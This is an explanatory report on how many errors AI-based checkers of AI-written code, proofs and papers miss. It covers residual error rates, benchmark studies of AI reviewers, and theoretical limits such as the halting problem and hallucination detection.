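# Can the errors that AI-based verification misses be bounded, and why can they not all be caught?

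## What AI-based verification is and how leftover errors are counted

In AI-based verification, an AI system checks a piece of work, usually one produced by another AI system, such as computer code, a mathematical proof, an answer to a factual question or a research paper. Programming offers the clearest example. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, writes about 90 percent of the code of Claude Code, the company's programming tool, according to *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Osmani, Lunt and Wang, 2026). Before a change goes up for approval, Claude runs the tests on it, and a second AI agent reads the changed lines in a fresh context. Further agents then look for bugs, and any unresolved finding blocks the change. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes the writer and the reviewer of code at OpenAI as "the same underlying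 model with different tasks".

AI systems still review only a minority of the AI-written changes in public code, though the number is large. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (Selvanayagam and Ghaleb, 2026) reports 2.8 million proposed changes on GitHub, a code-sharing site, that carry the signature of an AI author. AI systems reviewed 248,641 of them, and in 208,145 of those cases the same product wrote and reviewed the code. The practice may be more common inside companies. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, sponsored by a vendor of AI code review. In it, 47% said that their organisations rely on AI agents to review the code those agents wrote, and only 22% said that their organisations track the defects that reach production.

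### From flagged outputs to leftover faults

An *output* is one piece of AI-generated work that someone can judge right or wrong, such as a code change or an answer. A *fault* is an error in an output, judged against a stated standard. A *checker* is any procedure that accepts or flags outputs, whether a program, an AI model or a person carries it out. Papers usually call it a "verifier", or a "judge" if a language model does the checking. Errors are counted by output, so a code change with three bugs counts as one faulty output. A checker that flags that change because of a harmless oddity still gets credit for flagging a faulty output.

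Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 outputs are faulty. The *base rate*, the share of outputs that are faulty before any checking, is 10%. If the checker flags 800 of the faulty outputs, its *detection rate* is 80% and its *miss rate*, the share of faulty outputs that it accepts, is 20%. If it also flags 450 of the 9,000 correct outputs, its *false alarm rate* is 5%.

| | Flagged | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
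| Faulty | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Correct | 450 | 8,550 | 9,000 |
| Total | 1,250 | 8,750 | 10,000 |

The checker accepts 8,750 outputs, an *acceptance rate* of 87.5%, and 200 of them are faulty. The *residual error rate*, the share of accepted outputs that are faulty, is therefore 200 / 8,750, or 2.3%.

The general formula follows the same steps. Write p for the base rate, m for the miss rate and f for the false alarm rate. A share p of all outputs is faulty and the checker accepts a share m of those, so accepted faulty outputs make up pm of the whole. A share 1−p is correct and the checker accepts 1−f of those, so accepted correct outputs make up (1−p)(1−f). The two together are the acceptance rate, and dividing the faulty part by it gives

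residual error rate = pm / (pm + (1−p)(1−f)).

With the numbers above this is 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.855), again 2.3%. The formula is an instance of Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability given new evidence, which here is the checker's acceptance. *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) derives the complement, the share of accepted outputs that are correct, and restates it in a form that is easier to remember, in which acceptance multiplies the odds that an output is correct by (1−f)/m. In the example that factor is 0.95 / 0.20, or 4.75. The odds before checking are 9,000 to 1,000, or 9 to 1. After acceptance they are 8,550 to 200, or 42.75 to 1.

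The rate of missed faults *per output checked* is 200 / 10,000, or 2.0%, which equals pm. This rate is used to estimate how many faults will escape from the next 10,000 outputs, while the 2.3% is the risk to someone about to use an accepted output. The two rates are close here because the checker accepts most outputs, and the gap widens as it accepts fewer.

### When only the base rate changes

Leave the checker exactly as it is and send it better or worse work. The residual error rate moves a great deal:

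| Base rate | Faulty outputs accepted | All outputs accepted | Residual error rate | Share of flags that hit a real fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20 | 9,425 | 0.2% | 14% |
| 5% | 100 | 9,125 | 1.1% | 46% |
| 10% | 200 | 8,750 | 2.3% | 64% |
| 30% | 600 | 7,250 | 8.3% | 87% |
| 50% | 1,000 | 5,750 | 17.4% | 94% |

The residual error rate therefore depends on both the checker and the source of the work. The last column shows the opposite trend. When faults are rare, most flags are false alarms, so whoever investigates them will spend most of the time on correct work.

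Doctors know this effect from diagnostic tests. *How to Ease the Pain of Taking a Diagnostic Point of Care* gives the example of a test that correctly identifies 90% of people with a condition and 80% of people without it. A negative result is correct 89% of the time when half the population has the condition, and 99% of the time when 5% has it.

All of this assumes that the miss rate and the false alarm rate stay fixed when the base rate changes. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* treats the corresponding medical rates as stable for practical purposes, though features of the population can shift them. *The predictive receiver operating characteristic curve* states more precisely that the rates stay fixed only if nothing but the presence of disease affects the test result. This condition looks doubtful for AI checkers. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM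 Harnesses* (2026) points out that a checker can be excellent on random errors and still miss many of the errors its own generator tends to make. The errors of a stronger generator may also be harder to spot. Suppose a new model halves the base rate from 10% to 5%, but the remaining faults are subtle and the miss rate doubles to 40%. The checker now accepts 200 faulty outputs and 9,025 correct ones. The residual error rate is 2.2%, almost the same as before, although the model makes half as many mistakes.

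The acceptance rate does not measure quality either. In the base example, 90% of the outputs are correct and the checker accepts 87.5%. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the extreme case of a judge that marks every answer correct, so its score is 100% however many answers are actually correct. They also work out where the bias changes direction. For the checker in the example, this happens when 20% of outputs are faulty. The acceptance rate understates the share of correct outputs below that error rate and overstates it above. At exactly 20% the two are equal because the checker accepts 400 faulty outputs and rejects 400 correct ones.

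### Misses need false alarms beside them

A checker that flags every output has a miss rate of zero, but its residual error rate is undefined (zero divided by zero) because it accepts no outputs. By convention, Aksu assigns a reliability of zero to a system that never commits to an answer. *VerifierBench* (2026), a test of language models that write programs to check the work of AI agents, found enough checkers that flag everything to name them "all-reject" verifiers. Its scoring rule gives them no more credit than any other verifier that always gives the same verdict.

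Less extreme cases are harder to notice. Let a checker flag 80% of outputs at random, without looking at them. Its miss rate is 20%, the same as in the base example. But it accepts 200 faulty outputs and only 1,800 correct ones, so the residual error rate is 10%, the base rate again, and the checking has achieved nothing. Or let a very suspicious checker flag 99% of faulty outputs and 90% of correct ones. It accepts 910 outputs, of which 10 are faulty, a residual error rate of 1.1%. That is better than the 2.3% of the base example, at the price of 8,100 correct outputs held back. (Here the distance between the two ways of counting is plain, since faults let through per output checked are only 0.1%.)

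The opposite failure is a checker that flags almost nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026), on AI judges that monitor transaction agents, argues that when a judge reports zero defects, its user cannot bound the true defect rate without independent labels from people.

To decide how many false alarms are tolerable, Trębacz and colleagues weigh the expected benefit of each reported problem against its expected burden. The benefit is the chance that the problem is real times what catching it saves. The burden is the effort of having a person verify it, plus the chance that it is spurious times the damage a false alarm does. They accepted missing some real problems to reduce false alarms, because developers bypass a reviewer that raises too many, and the reviewer can't catch errors in work that bypasses it.

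The published names for these rates can mislead, because papers use the same name for different quantities. *KernelAudit* (2026) studies programs that check AI-written code for graphics processors. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) examines whether a language model that checks solutions improves on the model that wrote them. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses AI judges to certify failure rates. Here is how their terms, and those of the works above, apply to the base example.

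| Name in the paper | Where | What it measures | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| False-accept rate | *KernelAudit* | Share of accepted outputs that are faulty | 2.3% |
| False-acceptance rate | Aksu | Share of faulty outputs that the checker accepts | 20% |
| Precision | *When Does Verification Pay Off?* | Share of accepted outputs that are correct | 97.7% |
| Precision | Trębacz and colleagues | Share of reported problems that are real | 64% |
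| True positive rate | Lee and colleagues | Share of correct outputs that the judge accepts | 95% |
| True positive rate | Feng and colleagues | Share of faulty outputs that the judge flags | 80% |

### Three claims that sound alike

An accept verdict establishes that a particular output is correct only if the checker is *sound*, meaning that it never accepts an output that lacks the property it checks. The checker in the example is not sound. It accepts 200 faulty outputs along with 8,550 correct ones, and the verdict alone gives no way to tell them apart. Trębacz and colleagues warn that teams could nonetheless start to treat a clean review as a guarantee of safety.

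"At most 3% of accepted outputs are faulty, with 95% confidence" is a claim about a whole stream of outputs. The example assumes 200 leftover faults, but a real team does not know the number and must have people label a sample, then compute a limit from it. The 95% means that the method, used repeatedly, gives a limit that is too low at most 5% of the time. Feng and colleagues test this type of claim by presuming that a model's failure rate is at or above a chosen tolerance. They certify the model only when the evidence against that presumption is strong enough to keep the risk of a wrong certificate below a set level. Their failure rate covers all of the model's outputs, so it corresponds to the base rate, and a limit on it is not by itself a limit on the faults among accepted outputs.

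Even a correct limit on the error rate of the whole stream can give the wrong idea of how likely a particular output is to be faulty. Suppose that 750 of the 8,750 accepted outputs are changes to security code, and that 150 of the 200 leftover faults are among them. The residual error rate is 2.3% over the whole stream, but 20% among the security changes and 0.6% among the rest.

A benchmark score such as 93.5% measures a checker's accuracy on a fixed set of test cases with known answers. The checker in the example has this accuracy because it gives the right verdict on 800 faulty and 8,550 correct outputs out of 10,000. A checker that accepts everything would score 90% on the same cases, but its residual error rate would be 10% instead of 2.3%. On a benchmark where half the cases are faulty, the same two checkers would score 87.5% and 50%. To work out the residual error rate, one needs the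 checker's miss rate and false alarm rate separately, the base rate of errors in the work being checked, and some reason to believe that the checker errs as often on that work as it did on the test cases.

### Correct by what standard

All of these rates assume that someone can tell which outputs are faulty. This is easy for a sum, but "correct" could mean several things for a code change: that it passes the tests, that it does what the user wanted, or that it also leaves the rest of the system in good order. An output can meet one of these standards and fail another. *KernelAudit* judges each program against a written contract and reports its results relative to those contracts. Under a strict reading, even two of the handwritten programs that a checker had accepted show evidence of a fault. Many organisations have no such contract. In the survey that Kerner reports, 14% of respondents said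 their organisations have clearly defined and consistently applied standards for reviewing AI-generated code.

Comparing an answer with a reference does not always show whether it is correct either. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) collects cases in which the reference was wrong or incomplete, and others in which a rule-based checker rejected a correct answer because of its notation or formatting. An error in the reference can cause a checker's correct verdict to be counted as an error, or a real error by the checker to be missed.

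Experts also disagree. Lee and colleagues assume in a footnote that human disagreement is absent or that a fixed protocol resolves it. This is a reasonable starting point for the mathematics, but it is a large assumption for tasks such as reviewing research papers. When a judgement remains unresolved, the error rate is best reported as a range. If no one could decide whether 100 of the accepted outputs in the example were faulty, in addition to the 200 that clearly are, the residual error rate would lie between 2.3% and 3.4%.

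If a stricter expert reviews the same 10,000 outputs and counts another 300 as faulty, 285 of which the checker had accepted, the base rate rises from 10% to 13% and the miss rate from 20% to 37%, while the false alarm rate stays at 5%. Although the checker's verdicts are unchanged, the residual error rate rises from 2.3% to 5.5%.

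## How many errors AI checkers find in tests

A checker's miss rate can be measured only on work whose errors are already known. The simplest way to get such work is to insert errors into finished work that seems sound. The tester keeps a list of the inserted errors and gives the checker the altered copies without the list. The share of inserted errors that the checker reports estimates its detection rate for errors of that kind. Running the checker on unaltered copies shows how often it raises false alarms, although some apparent false alarms may be real errors, since real work is seldom flawless.

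Planting errors cannot measure the base rate of errors, since the tester decides how many to plant. The results apply to accidental errors only to the extent that the planted ones resemble them. Tests on research papers also generally count individual errors instead of faulty papers, so a checker that finds one of ten errors in a paper scores 10%, not 100%.

*A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research* (2026) applies the method to scientific code that AI agents write. The developers planted 65 defects, each in its own copy of their software, and added 69 harmless changes as controls. Their automatic checks and an AI code review together stopped 64 of the defects. The review stage received 47 of the defects, and the developers tried eight models as the reviewer. The models found between 31 and 46 of the 47 and wrongly rejected between 0 and 40 of the harmless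 changes. The developers chose the model that found the most defects, which also wrongly rejected the most harmless changes. If 1,000 of 10,000 outputs were faulty, that model would, at the same rates, miss about 21 of them and reject about 5,200 correct ones.

### Planted errors in research papers

For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors, ten in each of ten psychology papers, using a list of 62 error types. The models found nearly all of the first set, so Litvak made the errors subtler, partly by deleting text, such as a sentence explaining how a study calculated its main outcome. Versions of Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini reviewed the papers between March and June 2026, as did two commercial tools, Refine.ink and Reviewer3. A language model compared their comments with the planted errors.

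The best system, GPT-5.5 with high reasoning effort, found 71 of the 100 errors. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 60, Refine.ink 57, Gemini 3.1 Pro 42 and Reviewer3, the worst, 30. Together, all the systems found 93, and the general-purpose models alone found 91, because the systems miss partly different errors. Running the same model three times added nothing. The seven errors that no system found were all omissions. In one paper, for example, Litvak had removed the details of preregistration and the statement that the authors had reported all measures, manipulations and exclusions.

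Litvak did not measure false alarms, which makes the 93 hard to interpret. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the ten papers to find its 71 errors, and the eleven configurations that Litvak lists made more than 3,600 in total. Some of the other comments surely identify real weaknesses in the original papers, but nobody has counted how many. Litvak also only spot-checked the planted errors and the AI's matching by hand.

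That last gap can distort the measured detection rate. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) used the same method on papers from eight subject areas, and its best configuration found 71.6% of the planted errors, almost exactly Litvak's top score. Its authors examined 40 of the planted errors by hand and judged 33 to be real errors, 2 not to be errors and 5 ambiguous. If only that share (82.5%) of the whole set were real errors, and all the ones the checker found were real, its true detection rate would be 87%.

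Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, tested twelve systems on 15 astrophysics papers and 15 machine-learning papers, with 357 planted errors in all. They made four copies of each paper: one clean, and three with an error of each of four types. They also graded how obvious each error was. A subtle numerical error might be a number that differs in the second decimal place between the abstract and the body, and a blatant one might be percentages that add up to more than 100. The table gives the detection rates of the two systems with the highest totals. One is Skepthical, the team's own reviewer, which combines several models, runs code and computer algebra, and fetches the cited papers. The other is a single call to GPT-5.5 with a 978-line prompt.

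| Type of error | Skepthical, astrophysics | GPT-5.5, astrophysics | Skepthical, machine learning | GPT-5.5, machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citations | 46.7% | 18.2% | 53.3% | 57.8% |
| Numbers | 80.0% | 79.5% | 91.1% | 91.1% |
| Mathematics | 73.8% | 75.6% | 77.8% | 91.1% |
| General issues | 82.2% | 72.7% | 84.4% | 84.4% |
| All | 70.6% | 61.3% | 76.7% | 81.1% |

The same GPT-5.5 set-up missed fewer than half of the citation errors in machine learning, but more than four in five in the other field. Zubeldia and colleagues suggest that the models' knowledge covers the machine-learning literature better, and that more of the citation errors in that field needed only general knowledge to spot.

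The strongest systems found 57–73% of the subtle errors. Two small models trained specifically for reviewing found under 5% of even the blatant ones. The prompt mattered almost as much as the model. Claude Code found 28.8% of the astrophysics errors when given a one-sentence request for a referee report, and 61.0% when given detailed instructions with the same model and tools. It wrote 21 Python scripts to check the papers when given the detailed instructions, and none when given the short request.

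For most systems, fewer than 10% of the flags on clean copies were clearly false, but among flags about mathematics the share was 30% in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning. These are shares of flags, not false alarm rates. Skepthical raised 106 flags on the 15 clean astrophysics papers, about seven each, and only 2.8% of those flags were clearly false. Rejecting every flagged paper would still mean rejecting most of the clean ones. AI judges made nearly all of these decisions, and a person checked the matching of detections for only one paper.

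AI checkers score much lower on other kinds of error. *ProReviewer* (2026) reports a best detection rate of 27% on 115 papers, each with one planted error that altered a finding, a result or a conclusion. The models tested were different and mostly weaker, and a system got credit only if its final review listed the error as a weakness. Some errors appeared in a system's working log but not in its review.

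### Real defects in code

Tests on code can use real bugs instead of planted ones, because developers record the bugs they fix. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) started from reported bugs in open-source Python projects and traced the repaired lines back to the pull request (the proposed change) that had introduced each bug. An AI model removed the bugs it classified as impossible to prevent through review. The paper then tested eight AI reviewers and a commercial tool on 174 of these pull requests.

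The best systems found about a third of the known defects. GPT-5.2 found more of the severe defects (45.8%) than of the medium ones (27.0%). The commercial tool, Gemini Code Assist, found only 8.1% of defects, although 78.0% of its comments were useful. Missed defects don't lower the usefulness figure because it is a share of the comments made. In the example of 10,000 outputs, with a false alarm rate of 5%, a checker that finds 8.1% of faults leaves a residual error rate of 9.7%, barely below the base rate of 10%, while one that finds a third leaves 7.2%.

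Usefulness is also hard to measure. In the first version of *CR-Bench* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.2 was made to criticise and extend its own review. Its detection rate rose from 27.0% to 32.8%, but the share of useful comments fell from 83.6% to 66.1%. The second version used the same technique but changed the scoring, and both detection and usefulness rose for every model. The trade-off in the first version may therefore be due more to the scoring than to the reviewers.

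GPT-5.2 did far better on a different collection of natural defects. *From Static to Dynamic* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected 2,269 review tasks from pull requests that had gone through several rounds of human review. The answer key was the defects the human reviewers had raised. GPT-5.2 found 56.1% of them, and Claude Haiku 4.5, the best model, found 63.0%. Part of the difference between GPT-5.2's results on the two collections comes from how the defects were selected. People had noticed every defect in this collection, whereas every bug in *CR-Bench-v2* had entered the code despite whatever review the change received. Zheng and colleagues also excluded pull requests that later turned out to have introduced bugs. The models they tested also saw the earlier discussion, and many of the defects concern naming and documentation.

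Both answer keys are incomplete, so a reviewer that finds a real bug outside the key gets no credit for it. *PROBE* (2026) reports that leading coding agents find different bugs from the ones maintainers fix, so real bugs may often go uncredited.

Newer models score higher, at least on security flaws. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026) ran them as agents inside coding tools, without showing them the later fixes. GPT-6 sol found 76.2% of the vulnerabilities and Claude Opus 5.5 found 74.0%, compared with 55.8% for the older GPT-5.6 sol. "About a third" therefore understates what the best reviewers can now do, though security flaws may also be easier to find than the mixed bugs in *CR-Bench-v2*.

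### Wrong patches accepted, correct code rejected

A harder case for a reviewer is a patch that looks right and passes the tests. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, collected 90 patches that AI agents had written for Django, a Python web framework, and that had passed a benchmark's original tests. After running stronger tests and later rechecking every label, they classed 55 patches as wrong and 35 as correct. Three Claude 5.5 models reviewed each patch at three effort levels. They could read the code and run their own tests. The table shows the share of wrong patches that they accepted.

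| Model | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 67% | 47% | 45% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 65% | 60% | 49% |
| Haiku 5.5 | 78% | 64% | 51% |

Every model did better with more effort, though Opus gained almost nothing beyond medium. The choice of model mattered less at high effort, where the cheapest model came within six points of the most expensive. Opus rejected 2 of the 35 correct patches at each effort level. If its high-effort rates held in the running example, it would accept 455 faulty outputs and about 8,490 correct ones, a residual error rate of 5.1%.

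Some of those accepted patches may not be faulty. For 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the failing test may check for something that wasn't requested in the original bug report. Without those 32, high effort no longer has a statistically clear advantage over low effort for any model. Opus had also memorized many of the official repairs. Given only the bug report, it reproduced 67% of the changed lines that the report did not contain. The reviews in which it used this memory did worse, accepting 71% of wrong patches, against 46% for the others, though harder patches could explain part of that difference.

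Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, found the opposite fault, with models often rejecting correct code. They gave five older models more than 700 short programming tasks, each with a correct and a buggy solution, and asked whether the code met the description, without letting the models run anything. On one set of basic Python tasks, GPT-4o rejected 36% of the correct solutions when asked for a plain yes or no, and 88% when also asked for an explanation and a fix. The share of buggy solutions it accepted fell from 3.7% to almost zero with the same change of prompt. (The paper calls a rejected correct solution a "false negative"; this report calls it a false alarm.) Nearly half of the models' stated reasons for rejecting correct code were claims of faulty logic, and another 14% were based on a requirement that the task had not stated.

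The reviewers that Shen and colleagues tested were too lenient, and those that Jin and Chen tested were too strict. The lenient reviewers had newer models, tools and a prompt to reject only for unmet requirements or functional defects that matter. Because the studies differ in all these ways, their results do not show which difference made the reviewers lenient.

### Comparing the designs

| Study | Faults | Who or what supplied the answer key | Best share found | False alarms |
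|---|---|---|---|---|
| Litvak | Planted in papers | Author and an AI model | 71% | Not measured |
| Zubeldia and colleagues | Planted in papers | AI models, with mechanical checks | 81% | Share of flags only |
| Pereira and colleagues, second version | Natural, missed before merging | Developers' fixes, described by AI | 34% | Share of comments only |
| Zheng and colleagues | Natural, noticed by reviewers | Human comments, extracted by AI | 63% | Share of comments only |
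| Shen and colleagues | Natural, in AI-written patches | Stronger tests, then a recheck | 55% | 6% of correct patches |
| Jin and Chen | Known bugs in short programs | Benchmark solutions | 100% | 59% or more of correct programs |

The 100% in the last row belongs to GPT-4o.

Planting faults in a test tells researchers exactly which errors a checker should find, but the faults are artificial. Using natural faults avoids that problem but makes the answer key less certain. In either kind of test, labels made by AI add errors. When Pereira and colleagues asked three developers to label 60 review comments, the study's AI judge agreed with the majority on 71.7% of them, and the developers often disagreed with each other.

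AI checkers probably also score lower when they read a code change without running it. The reviewers in *CR-Bench-v2* could not execute code, except possibly the commercial tool, whose workings are undisclosed. On the astrophysics papers, Zubeldia and colleagues found that giving Claude Opus 4.7 tools, with the same prompt, raised detection by 12 points for numerical errors and 16 for mathematical ones.

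### Why a benchmark rate is not a bound elsewhere

How hard a benchmark is depends partly on its author's choices. Nearly every model would have scored high on Litvak's first set of errors, and the 71% comes from the harder set that Litvak replaced it with. Both sets consisted of errors in psychology papers, but neither was based on a count of the errors psychologists actually make.

The mix of faults matters even if the checker's rate on each type stays fixed. An overall detection rate is a weighted average: if a share w₁ of faults belongs to type 1, which the checker detects at rate d₁, and so on, then

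overall detection rate = w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + w₃d₃ + …

GPT-5.5's four detection rates on the astrophysics papers average about 61% when the fault types are weighted equally, as in the test. If 70% of the faults were citation errors and each other type made up 10%, the average would be 36%. Among 1,000 faulty outputs with one fault each, the checker would then miss about 645 instead of 385. With the same checker and a false alarm rate of 5%, the residual error rate would rise from 4.3% to 7.0%.

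The rates for each type also change. Vendors replace models, sometimes under the same name, so Litvak lists the date of every run. A team that uses a shorter prompt or turns off a tool is also using a different checker from the one in the benchmark.

Finally, some faults in the work being checked belong to types that the benchmark does not contain. Let u be their share of all faults. If the checker still detects the tested types at rate d, its overall detection rate lies between (1−u)d, if it misses every fault of the other types, and (1−u)d + u, if it catches them all. With d at 61% and u at 20%, the range is 49% to 69%. Planted errors can't show how large u is, so it must be estimated from a sample of the work being checked, labelled by someone who can recognise the faults.

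## Why no checker can catch every error

Newer models find more errors than older ones, so the number missed in these tests will fall. But even a perfect model would miss some, because no procedure can predict what every program will do and some faults don't show up in anything the checker examines.

### Programs that no procedure can judge

The *halting problem* is to determine whether a given program will ever stop when run on a given input. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can do this correctly in every case. Suppose a program D could. Then one could write a program G that takes any program's code and uses D to predict whether that program stops when given its own code as input. G runs forever if D predicts that the program stops, and stops if D predicts that it runs forever. When G is given its own code, D's prediction about G is therefore wrong, so D cannot exist.

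*Rice's theorem* (1953) extends this to almost every question about what programs do. A property of programs is *semantic* if it depends on their behaviour and not on their text, and *non-trivial* if some programs have it and others lack it. The theorem states that no program can decide, for every program, whether that program has a given non-trivial semantic property. Sorting every list correctly is a semantic property, as are most standards for correct code, whereas containing a loop is a property of the text and is easy to check. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) apply the theorem to AI systems in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, showing that no program can decide, for an arbitrary AI system, whether all its outputs meet a given standard.

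No checker can always answer, catch every fault and never raise a false alarm, because such a checker would solve the halting problem, which no program can do. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) proves this using the rule that a program must never "open the safe", which stands for any forbidden operation. For any program M and input w, one can write a new program that first simulates M on w and then opens the safe. The new program opens the safe exactly when M stops on w, so a perfect checker would flag it if M stops and accept it if M runs forever. The checker could therefore determine whether any program stops on any input.

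A language model is a program, so the argument covers AI judges too. Any checker that always answers must be wrong about infinitely many programs. If it were wrong about only finitely many, adding a table of the right answers for those programs would make it the perfect checker that the theorem rules out.

Hard cases can look ordinary. Pérez-Acle describes a short program that searches the even numbers for one that is not the sum of two primes, and opens the safe if it finds one. The program is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which was an open problem when the paper appeared in November 2026. Tests of up to a million steps found nothing wrong. A similar program, built on the false conjecture that every square is below one million, failed at step 1,001.

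### What giving up one demand buys

The impossible checker has to meet four demands at once. Dropping any one of them removes the obstacle, at a price:

| Demand dropped | A checker that then works | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Always answer | Runs the program and flags it if the safe opens | Never reaches a verdict on safe programs that run forever |
| Never miss a fault | Runs the program for 1,000 steps and accepts it if the safe stays shut | Accepts programs that open the safe later |
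| Never raise a false alarm | Accepts only programs that contain no instruction to open the safe | Flags safe programs in which that instruction never runs |
| Judge every program | Takes only programs with a time limit, and runs each one to its limit | Takes as long as the program itself |

Working systems make these trade-offs. The eBPF verifier, which checks small extensions to an operating system's kernel, accepts only those it can prove safe, so it rejects some safe ones. The Ethereum blockchain limits how much computation each transaction can use.

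In the first row of the table, watching a program will eventually expose any violation of "never open the safe", but no amount of watching can establish that the program will keep the rule. For the requirement that a program eventually answers every request, Pérez-Acle proves that no procedure can confirm every compliant program, and none can confirm every non-compliant one. A requirement is easier to certify if the program meets it by visibly doing something, such as calling an audit function before it first writes to a file, because a finite record can then show that the requirement has been met and can't later be broken.

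The last row offers limited reassurance in practice. Melo and colleagues point out that an ordinary neural network always stops and takes inputs of a fixed size, so a checker could try all 2^L inputs of L bits. At 300 bits, fewer than 40 characters of plain text, there are already more possible inputs than atoms in the observable universe. They prefer to run the standard as a filter, replacing any output that fails it with a harmless one. This works if someone can write the standard as a program, which is hard for most outputs.

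No shortcut is right every time, either. Pérez-Acle considers programs with a budget of T steps and constructs one that runs the checker on its own code, then does the opposite of what the checker predicts. Any prediction the checker makes within the budget is wrong, so a checker that is always right must use roughly T steps on this program. In a simulation with eight checkers and budgets from 8 to 1,024 steps, the seven faster checkers were wrong every time about the programs built against them, while the one that ran the program for its whole budget was always right.

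The results for random programs were very different. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million of them, between 4 and 24 instructions long, and 1.6% were unsafe. Among the longest programs, a test of 8 steps missed 30.2% of the unsafe ones and a test of 32 steps missed 0.2%. A test of 128 steps missed no unsafe programs of any length. Code written by an AI system isn't random, and it isn't usually designed to fool its checker, so neither result predicts a miss rate for it. But the contrast shows that we can learn little about typical work from a worst-case theorem.

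### Accuracy and trust

A checker can avoid all mistakes by abstaining when it is unsure, but some correct work then goes uncertified. To show this, Pérez-Acle constructs a program that searches for a certificate of its own safety that is valid under the checker's rules, and opens the safe if it finds one. A sound checker cannot certify this program, since the certificate would make it unsafe. So the search never succeeds, the safe stays shut, and the program is safe but uncertified. Its code is only slightly longer than the checker's. Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, similarly uses a measure of complexity to conclude that any fixed sound verifier leaves some sufficiently complex compliant cases uncertified. A separate proof for each case remains possible, and that is the usual way around the general limit.

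Anyone who knows that the checker is sound can see that Pérez-Acle's program is safe, although the checker cannot certify it. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, build on this gap to prove that no AI system can be accurate, trusted and human-level in its reasoning all at once. They call a system *accurate* if it never makes a false claim, though it may answer "don't know". A system is *trusted* if some people assume that it is accurate, and it is a *human-level reasoning* system if it has some chance of solving every problem that a human can provably solve.

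The proof uses a program D that takes as input the code of a program P and a record of a run of the AI system A. If the record is a valid run in which A concludes that P always stops, D runs P on the same two inputs and returns a different output from P's. Otherwise, D stops at once. If A is accurate, D always stops, because it only runs programs that A has rightly judged to stop. But an accurate A can never conclude that D always stops. If it did, someone could give D its own code and the record of that run, and D would have to return an output different from its own. People who trust A can therefore prove that D always stops, while A must answer "don't know".

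The problem remains even when the system has to meet weaker requirements. Panigrahy and Sharan also consider a system that always stops and gives probabilities that need only be within 25 percentage points of the truth. This system must still abstain on some program that stops with a probability of at least 99%. Extending the system to handle that program does not solve the problem, because the extended system must abstain on another such program.

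The theorem matters less for checking than its wording suggests. An accurate system lets no faults through, so it fails by leaving correct work undecided. The definition of human-level reasoning is also very strict, since a system fails it by leaving a single problem unsolved. Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that their results concern the worst case and that such a system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. The human proof that the program stops also relies on trusting that A is accurate, and it fails if A is not.

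### Learning what is false from what is true

Many outputs are statements of fact, and a checker has to learn from somewhere which statements are true. A *hallucination* is a false statement that a model presents as true. In *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) study detection as a game that starts with a numbered collection of possible worlds, each defined by the set of statements true in it. (The paper calls these sets "languages".) An adversary secretly picks one world, K, as the real one, and also picks the set G of statements the model produces.

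At each step the adversary reveals one true statement, in any order, but it must eventually reveal every true statement. The detector may check finitely many times whether a statement belongs to a possible world or to G. It then guesses whether G contains anything false. The detector succeeds *in the limit* if, whatever the adversary picked, its guesses are all correct from some step onwards. This definition sets no deadline for that step and doesn't require the detector to identify it.

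Karbasi and colleagues prove that a successful detector exists exactly when the collection is *identifiable in the limit*, meaning that some procedure, shown the same true statements, eventually settles on the right world, K. Building a detector from such a procedure is straightforward. Once the procedure has settled on K, the detector compares more and more of the model's statements with K and will eventually find a false one if there is any.

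For the other direction, suppose a detector exists. We can then use it to find K. A candidate world that lacks some true statement is ruled out when that statement appears. A candidate that contains every true statement plus some false ones is never ruled out this way, but the detector will eventually report a hallucination if it is given the candidate's statements as if a model had produced them. Eventually, the first candidate on the list that passes both tests is K.

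The paper illustrates the game with whole numbers as statements. The first world consists of the multiples of 1, the second of the multiples of 2, and so on. If the real world is the even numbers, a model that produces the multiples of 4 makes no errors, but one that produces the multiples of 3 does. Karbasi and colleagues mistakenly write that no detector exists for this collection. The smallest multiple of i is i, so a learner that always guesses the world whose number is the smallest seen so far will end up at the right world, and by the paper's theorem this means a detector exists.

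One collection that defeats every detector consists of the sets {1}, {1, 2}, {1, 2, 3} and so on, together with the set of all whole numbers. Suppose the model produces every whole number. The adversary shows the number 1 repeatedly until the detector reports a hallucination, which it must eventually do because the real world might be {1}. The adversary then repeats 2 until the detector reports a hallucination again, since the real world might be {1, 2}, and does the same with 3, 4 and so on. Every whole number eventually appears, so the real world is the set of all whole numbers and the model has made no errors, but the detector has raised infinitely many false alarms.

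Detection is difficult because a list of true statements never shows that anything is false. If the adversary must instead reveal all statements, true and false, each with a correct label, detection becomes possible for every countable collection. The detector reports a hallucination as soon as it finds that a statement labelled false is in G, and until then it reports none.

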